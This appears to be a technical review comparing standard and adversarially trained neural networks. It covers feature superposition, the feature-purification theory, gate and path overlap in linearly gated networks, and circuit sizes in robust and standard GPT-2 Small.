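| One hidden layer with 512 units, MNIST | Effective features | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Effective features | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Effective features | Up to four times as many |

When the researchers narrowed the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the growth in the late layers disappeared. They distinguish two regimes, scarcity and abundance. Under scarcity, the task is hard for a network of that size, and adversarial training forces it to give up features. Under abundance, the network has spare capacity and adds features that help it resist attacks.

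This could reconcile the studies. The toy models have limited capacity by design, and ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10. It would also mean that one can't infer a network's robustness from its amount of superposition, since robust networks can have more or less of it than standard ones.

Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. If a robust network used the same four features more equally, F could rise from 2.6 to 4 without any new feature. The TopK error could fall in the same layer, in which case Gorton and Lewis would infer less superposition from the lower error, while Bereska and colleagues would infer more from the higher F. The same penalty weight λ also has less effect on a layer with larger activations, because scaling up the activations increases the squared error faster than the penalty. When the penalty is weak, an autoencoder tends to split one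 feature into several, and in a test by Bereska and colleagues, the feature count then kept rising with the size of the dictionary. Applying both measures to the same networks, after rescaling the activations, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

Bereska and colleagues recommend using their counts to compare networks rather than as literal numbers of features. They also list results that the two regimes don't explain. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training raised the count, and stronger training reduced it below the starting point.

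The drop in the number of features in the early layers of the ResNet-18 fits the idea that robust networks filter out fragile detail near the input. The increase in the late layers seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that a robust ResNet-18 has fewer object units in its last layers. But they labelled single units, and a network can have fewer units with a clear label while having more features that are each spread over several units.

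### Purifying features

Unlike the earlier accounts, *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) argues that adversarial training mostly does not change which features a network represents. In this theory, ordinary training already finds the right features but mixes a small amount of all the others into each one, and adversarial training removes that mixture.

They prove this for artificial pictures that are sums of a few features out of a long list. The features have perpendicular directions M_1, M_2 and so on, as many as the input has dimensions, so nothing forces them to overlap. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the feature values, with weights w*_j. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units learns to predict it. After ordinary training, the weights w_i of a typical successful unit are approximately

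$$w_i \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j'\neq j} w^*_{j'}M_{j'}$$

Here d is the number of features, k is roughly the number present in one picture, and Θ(k/d) means a number of about that size. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture. It accumulates because gradient descent follows only the immediate effect of small changes, and a small step towards the features that go with the label always helps a little, so every unit picks up some of this direction. Ordinary pictures contain so few features at a time that the mixture barely affects the output, so training doesn't remove it. More data doesn't help, and even a network that started with pure features would acquire the mixture.

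A made-up example shows why such a faint mixture matters. Suppose there are 10,000 features, and a picture contains 64 of them, each with a value of 0.125 or −0.125. Each unit has weight 1 on its own feature and 0.0064 on each of the others, with signs that follow the label. On an ordinary picture, the mixture typically shifts a unit by about 0.006, far less than a feature's value of 0.125. Units below a threshold output zero, so only 64 units contribute to the score, which is typically about 1 in magnitude.

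An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 can change all 10,000 features by 0.0005 each. The mixture combines these changes into a shift of 0.032 in every unit, or about 2 in total over the 64 active units, which is enough to reverse the score. Without the mixture, the attacker does best by changing only the 64 features in the picture, which moves the score by at most 0.4.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training in this setting gives nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. Adversarial training from that point, even with a one-step attack, gives nearly perfect robust accuracy while changing only a tiny share of the weights. The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because the mixture depends on the data and labels, not on a network's random starting weights.

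This account is also compatible with the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. The mixture adds up the features according to their link with the label, so a new network could learn something about the classes from perturbations in that direction. Allen-Zhu and Li conjecture that adding such mixtures to the training images would have a similar effect.

### Purification in real networks

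Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and ResNets. They trained a network adversarially, froze the layers below a chosen one, and gave that layer and all later ones new random weights. They trained these layers on clean pictures and then on attacked ones, and compared each unit's weights before and after the training on attacked pictures. In the ResNet-34, this training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42% and lowered clean accuracy from over 80% to a little over 65%. For most units, the weights before and after had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8 or more, while the weights of different units had little similarity.

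A similarity of 0.8 is high for weight vectors with so many entries, but 36% of the squared length still lies in a new direction. The procedure also favours small changes, because the last step began from the standard weights and Allen-Zhu and Li stopped it as soon as accuracy matched that of the first robust network. They stopped then because units can change places if training continues. The experiment shows that a robust solution exists fairly close to a standard one, but networks that begin adversarial training from random weights need not end up near any particular standard network.

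They report that robust accuracy was 0% after the clean-training step, even with robust layers frozen underneath. Bakiskan and colleagues' network, however, stayed partly robust when they retrained only the last few convolutions. The two studies used different attacks and networks. If ordinary training makes every layer it updates less robust, retraining either early or late layers should do damage, though not necessarily by the same amount.

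Other results fit the theory more directly. Allen-Zhu and Li could reconstruct images from fewer first-layer features in a robust network than in a standard one. Perturbations against the standard networks were spread over many of these features, while those against robust networks involved fewer and looked more like parts of real images.

### What should happen to a single unit

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for a unit before and after adversarial training. Bereska and colleagues measure whole layers, so the middle column is an inference from their results:

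| | Dropping features | Adding features | Purifying features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it should happen | Little room for the task | Room to spare | Wherever ordinary training has left mixtures |
| Before training | The unit takes part in robust and non-robust features | The unit takes part in relatively few features | The unit has one main feature and a faint response to all the others |
| After training | It has lost its part in the non-robust ones | It takes part in more features, some of them new | It has the same main feature without the faint response |
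| Number of features in the layer | Falls | Rises | Stays about the same |

Lower interference can't show whether a network has purified its features or dropped some of them. In the example with 10,000 features, the shared mixture gives any two units' weights a cosine similarity of 0.30, and purification reduces this to zero without removing any features. The twofold difference in overlap that Gorton and Lewis found would therefore fit either explanation. Elimadi's count favours dropping, but only in a network that has to represent 100 features with 20 units. Allen-Zhu and Li assume more units than features, so their network doesn't have to drop features to fit the rest.

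Khan and colleagues found a shift from object units to colour units, which seems to count against purification, because the labels should have changed much less if units had kept their main features. But the two networks were trained separately, so units in one can't be matched to units in the other, and a label can change when a unit's response shifts only moderately.

A fairer test would start adversarial training from a standard network, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, and follow the same units over a full course of training. Bereska and colleagues suggest training one sparse autoencoder on a standard and a robust network together, so that both use the same dictionary. Adversarial training has dropped a feature if it disappears from the robust network, and purified it if it remains but no longer responds to attacks.

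## Tracing the paths a decision takes

Two networks could represent the same features in a layer and still connect them to the output differently, which would support the stronger version of the claim, about internal paths. Two studies compare these paths in standard and adversarially trained networks, one using small image classifiers built to make their paths easy to analyse and the other using a language model.

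### Gates that open and close paths

A ReLU works like a gate that is open for positive numbers and closed for negative ones. A path starts at one input value, runs through one unit in each layer and ends at an output. In a ReLU network without added constants, the output is a sum over all paths p:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_p x_p\,\prod_l G_{l,p}(x)\,\prod_l w_{l,p}$$

Here x_p is the input value where the path starts, each G is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, and each w is a weight along the path. A path with an input value of 2 and weights of 0.5 and 3 adds 3 to the output if all its gates are open, and nothing if any gate is closed.

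*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) studied deep linearly gated networks, which split the gates and the weights between two networks. The feature network receives the picture and sets the gates. It has no ReLUs, so each gate opens when a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant is positive. The value network receives a list of ones instead of the picture and computes the class scores through the open gates. An attacker can therefore change the scores only by opening or closing gates.

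They trained these networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, some normally and some adversarially with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. A version with four fully connected layers of 128 gates has about 210 billion paths from the 784 pixels to each output.

Attacks flipped fewer gates in the robust network than in the standard one. Each gate is open on one side of a flat boundary in pixel space and closed on the other. For many gates, the median distance from the pictures to this boundary was larger in the robust network. The robust network depends on the gates with the largest median distances, since it lost much of its accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures when Rao and colleagues disabled them.

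The distance is only a rough guide to how easily a gate flips, because it is a straight-line distance and the attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.3. A gate that depends on one pixel can flip only if that pixel is within 0.3 of its threshold, while a gate that depends equally on 100 pixels can flip from a distance of 3. The fully connected robust network was also much less accurate than the standard one on clean MNIST digits (66.4% against 97.7%), so not every difference between the two networks is related to robustness.

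Rao and colleagues also report that the standard network's gates were more similar than the robust network's to the principal components of the pictures, the directions in which pictures vary most. This is surprising because Goh's calculation implies that features along these directions are more robust. However, the similarity score is a plain product of a gate's weights and a component, so it grows with the size of the weights. The robust network's gates may have scored lower only because their weights are smaller.

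### Overlap between the paths of two classes

An attack that makes a network classify a three as an eight presumably opens some of the paths that real eights open. To measure this, Rao and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two classes and compared pictures in pairs. For each pair, they multiplied the two pictures' values for every path and added up the products, which in effect counts the paths open for both.

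This count is very sensitive to changes in the gates. If two pictures share half of their open gates in each of four layers, they share only a sixteenth of their open paths. The scores are therefore given as logarithms to base 2, where an increase of 1 means that the overlap doubles. These are six of the twelve pairs of classes tested, with the overlap always measured between pictures of different classes:

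| Classes | Standard: clean with clean | Standard: attacked with clean | Robust: clean with clean | Robust: attacked with clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 23.9 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 24.6 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 22.9 | 24.1 |
| T-shirts and pullovers | 28.7 | 30.7 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| Coats and sandals | 27.9 | 30.6 | 22.7 | 28.9 |
| Shirts and sneakers | 27.4 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 31.3 |

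For ones and sevens, the attack multiplied the overlap by about 56 in the standard network and by about 2 in the robust one. The increase was smaller in the robust network for all six pairs of digits, but for only three of the six clothing pairs.

Rao and colleagues conclude that robust networks use more diverse paths and keep the classes' paths apart during an attack. The claim about attacks is mostly right. For every pair of classes except shirts and sneakers, eleven of the twelve, the paths for attacked pictures overlapped less with those for clean pictures of the other class in the robust network than in the standard one. But on clean digits, the robust network's classes shared more paths than the standard network's for every pair, while on clean clothes they shared fewer for five of the six pairs. So the two kinds of network don't differ consistently in how far they separate the classes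 on clean pictures.

### Overlap between gates in convolutional networks

The convolutional versions allow a fairer comparison on MNIST because their clean accuracies are close, at 98.4% for the standard network and 97.5% for the robust one. Under PGD with a budget of 0.3, the standard network's accuracy fell to 0.05% and the robust one's to 78.9%.

Here Rao and colleagues compared single gates instead of whole paths. For each gate, they counted how many pictures of each class opened it. They divided the smaller of two classes' counts by the combined count and averaged the result over the gates, leaving out those that few pictures opened. A class compared with itself scores 100 in their results. (The formula as printed would give 50, so they presumably doubled it.)

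For zeros and ones, the attack raised the overlap from 59.7 to 78.1 in the standard network, but only from 66.2 to 70.2 in the robust one. Averaged over the 35 listed pairs of digits, the overlap rose from 72.8 to 81.4 in the standard network and from 78.4 to 81.6 in the robust one. On average, the two networks had nearly the same overlap under attack, and the robust network's increase was smaller because its overlap started higher.

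This suggests that the robust network's main advantage is that its gates change less, as one would expect from the smaller activation changes measured in other studies. The higher overlap on clean digits may come from gates that are open for almost every picture, like the always-active channels that Carletti and colleagues found in robust networks.

Rao and colleagues also searched for pictures that would open the gates typical of a class. When the gates came from attacked digits, the robust network's pictures still resembled the class, but the standard network's pictures were noise. An attack on the standard network therefore seems to open combinations of gates that have little to do with a digit's visible shape.

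None of these measurements compares the standard network's paths with the robust network's. The overlaps only compare pictures within one network. The count of open paths ignores the value network's weights, so a path that adds almost nothing to the score counts as much as one that decides it. The networks also have an unusual architecture and were tested only on small greyscale pictures.

### Two language models from one checkpoint

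Elimadi compared circuits in standard and robust versions of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-weight language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of one). Here, a circuit is a set of connections that reproduces a chosen behaviour when the rest of the model no longer carries the relevant information.

All the models started from the same published checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained weights. They then trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The standard model minimised the ordinary prediction loss. The robust models minimised a mixture of clean and adversarial loss:

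$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

For the adversarial loss, Elimadi perturbed the token embeddings with ten steps of PGD, using an ℓ2 budget equal to a fixed fraction of the average embedding norm. He trained six robust models, one for each combination of budget fraction (0.05, 0.075 or 0.10) and α (0.2 or 0.5). The main comparison uses the model with a fraction of 0.10 and an α of 0.5. The attack raised this model's loss by 0.362 and the standard model's by 1.642.

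In most comparisons of robust and standard networks, the two networks start from different random weights. Starting both from a shared checkpoint removes that problem. It was also necessary in practice, because a standard model that Elimadi trained from scratch on 9.9 billion tokens didn't learn the main test task.

That task is to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, the model should continue "Anna and Tom left the office, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". The standard model preferred the right name in 99.6% of 1,000 prompts and the robust one in 99.4%, so lost accuracy is unlikely to explain differences in how they do the task.

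### Features active during the task

Before tracing circuits, Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders on the activations entering the eighth block of each model. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 12,288 features and used 32 of them per token on average. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. Gorton and Lewis also found lower error for robust ImageNet classifiers.

Elimadi then counted the features that were active at the names or the final token in the prompts. The robust model had 1,196, which is 26% fewer than the standard model's 1,612. Training the autoencoders from two other random starting points gave similar counts.

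A count of active features gives a feature active on a single prompt the same weight as one active on all of them, so Elimadi also estimated each feature's effect on the model's preference for the right name. The 276 strongest features accounted for 90% of the total estimated effect in the robust model, compared with 343 in the standard one. These are nearly equal shares of each model's active features, 23.1% and 21.3%. The robust model therefore has fewer active features, but its preference isn't concentrated in a smaller share of them.

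This fits the same author's finding that adversarial training made toy models drop non-robust features. It doesn't show whether GPT-2 dropped features too, because the two autoencoders learned separate dictionaries. The robust model's 1,196 features could be a subset of the other model's 1,612 or mostly different ones.

### How edge attribution patching finds a circuit

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. This gives 32,491 possible connections, or edges, along which one part of the model can affect another. Elimadi searched them with edge attribution patching:

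1. Run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt with the two names swapped, so that the other name becomes the right answer.
2. For each edge, estimate how much the score would change if the edge carried its corrupted value instead of its clean one. The score is the gap between the model's outputs for the two names. The estimate multiplies the difference between the two values by the gradient of the score, averaged over five points between the corrupted and clean inputs.
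3. Keep the k edges with the largest estimated effects, whether positive or negative. Give all other edges their corrupted values.
4. Measure the score Y of the resulting circuit and calculate its faithfulness:

$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

F is 1 if the circuit's score matches the clean score, and 0 if it is no better than the corrupted model's. For example, if the clean score is 4, the corrupted score −4 and the circuit's score 3.2, F is 7.2/8, or 0.9.

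In this example, any circuit with F above 0.5 has a positive score and so already prefers the right name. Higher targets require the circuit to reproduce more of the strength of the model's preference. Elimadi counts a set of edges as a faithful circuit only if it reaches 85%.

### Circuit size at different targets

For each target, Elimadi recorded the first number of edges at which the circuit reached it, using 200 prompts. A second pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text called FineWeb, served as a check:

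| Faithfulness target | Standard | Robust | Standard, FineWeb | Robust, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

In the main pair, the standard model needs fewer edges at 70%, the models tie at 80% and 85%, and the robust model needs far fewer at 90% and 95%. At 95%, the standard model's circuit contains about half of the model's edges, while the robust model's circuit contains only 6%.

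The standard model's advantage at 70% is probably not general, since it reverses in the FineWeb pair. The robust model's advantage at the higher targets is more consistent. All six robust models trained on the first collection reached 90% with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. Two of them had failed a check that their robustness held against the ten-step attack as well as a one-step attack, but their circuits showed the same pattern.

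The exact ratios are uncertain because Elimadi tested only sizes that roughly double at each step. The robust model's count of 1,000 edges at the 90% target means it reached the target somewhere between 512 and 1,000. The standard model reached it between 2,000 and 4,000. The reported ratio is 4, but the true one could be from about 2 to nearly 8.

The faithfulness values themselves show where the large ratios come from:

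| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's curve is nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small change in the faithfulness target changes the required circuit size a lot. With 1,000 edges, the standard circuit is only four percentage points less faithful than the robust one. The robust curve dips from 97% to 92% before rising again. If we required faithfulness to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard one 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one.

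I think that the two models probably get most of their preference for the right name from a similar number of edges, but that the standard model gets the last tenth from weak contributions spread over thousands of edges. These contributions resemble the faint mixtures that, in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, adversarial training removes from image classifiers. Nobody has tested whether the weak edges in GPT-2 have the same origin.

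### Whether the robust circuit is really smaller

Edge attribution patching ranks edges by a gradient-based estimate, so it doesn't find the smallest possible circuit. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly between the corrupted and the clean values. Adversarial training makes a model respond less sharply to small changes, so the estimates may be more accurate in the robust model. If so, the method would rank that model's edges better and find a smaller circuit, even if an equally small one existed in the standard model. Replacing the edges' values directly, at least for the few thousand edges that matter here, would show whether this is a problem.

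Elimadi acknowledges that the results depend on the method. In a pilot, a different way of estimating the edges' effects produced much worse circuits for both models, though a programming error could have caused this.

It is also unclear how much circuit size varies between standard models, because Elimadi trained only one on each collection of text. Those models' circuits differed in size by a factor of two at the 95% target. The six robust models shared a checkpoint, training text and test prompts, so their results aren't independent. The circuit tables also omit the original checkpoint, so they don't show whether adversarial training made the circuit smaller or a billion more tokens of ordinary training made it larger.

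A second task gives weaker support. The model has to continue a sentence about a time span with an end year later than the start year. The robust model needed 2,000 edges to reach 95% and the standard one 8,000, but both reached 90% with 256. The models weren't equally good at this task either. On a scale where 0 means no preference for later years, the robust model scored 0.442 and the standard one 0.671, so Elimadi doesn't count the result as a test of the main claim.

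The study is a preprint by an independent researcher and covers one small language model and one well-matched task. It is still the most direct comparison available of the circuits in a standard and an adversarially trained model.

### The missing comparison of edges

A difference in size doesn't show that the two models use different paths. The robust model's 1,000 edges could all be among the standard model's 4,000, in which case robust training would have kept the main path and removed the weak ones. Or the two sets could have almost nothing in common. The overlap is also unknown at 85%, where both circuits have 1,000 edges. Elimadi doesn't report how many edges the circuits share or which layers the edges are in, so we can't tell from the study whether the models differ more in early or late layers.

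The overlap should be easy to calculate, because the models started from the same checkpoint and each head in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. Two sets of 1,000 edges chosen at random from 32,491 would share about 31. The overlap between two standard models would be a better baseline than this random overlap, since ordinary training on different text may also change which edges a model uses.

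### Circuits in image classifiers

No published work seems to compare circuits in a robust and a standard image classifier, though methods for finding such circuits exist. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits of edges in vision transformers, which it describes as a first. It makes a corrupted version of each photograph by replacing the object with plausible background, then removes edges one at a time if doing so hardly changes the score for the object's class.

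They also traced the circuits behind typographic attacks, in which words written on a picture mislead the model, and could counter the attacks by weakening the activations in those circuits. But typographic attacks are not small perturbations of the pixels, and they don't mention adversarially training the models they tested, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and OpenCLIP. A natural next experiment would be to apply the method to a standard and a robust transformer.

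Other studies trace the path a network's decision takes on a single picture. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) looks for the smallest set of units that preserves the network's prediction, and compares these sets for clean and adversarial pictures. This can show where an attack changes the path within one network, but not whether a robust network takes a different path on the clean picture.

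Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, come closer because they include adversarially trained networks. They measure each edge's strength as the size of its weight multiplied by the activation it carries. They keep only the edges whose weights grew least during training and summarise how these edges connect the units. A separate classifier could usually tell attacked pictures from clean ones using this summary.

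The detector worked almost as well on adversarially trained networks as on standard ones. Goibert and colleagues conclude that successful attacks on both kinds of network use these little-trained edges. If so, the attacks that still fool a robust network work similarly to those that fool a standard one. But the test compares clean and attacked pictures within each network, so the detector would work equally well even if the two networks used quite different edges on clean pictures.

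Any comparison of circuits should also check that they don't depend too much on the values used to replace the parts of the network left out of them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested this in CIFAR-10 networks. Circuits found by setting those parts to zero passed only 46.4% of the time, and those found by using averages passed 33.3% of the time. Circuits found by a slower method that verifies each step mathematically always passed, and were about the same size. Two circuits of the same size from one network can therefore differ in how reliably they reproduce its behaviour.
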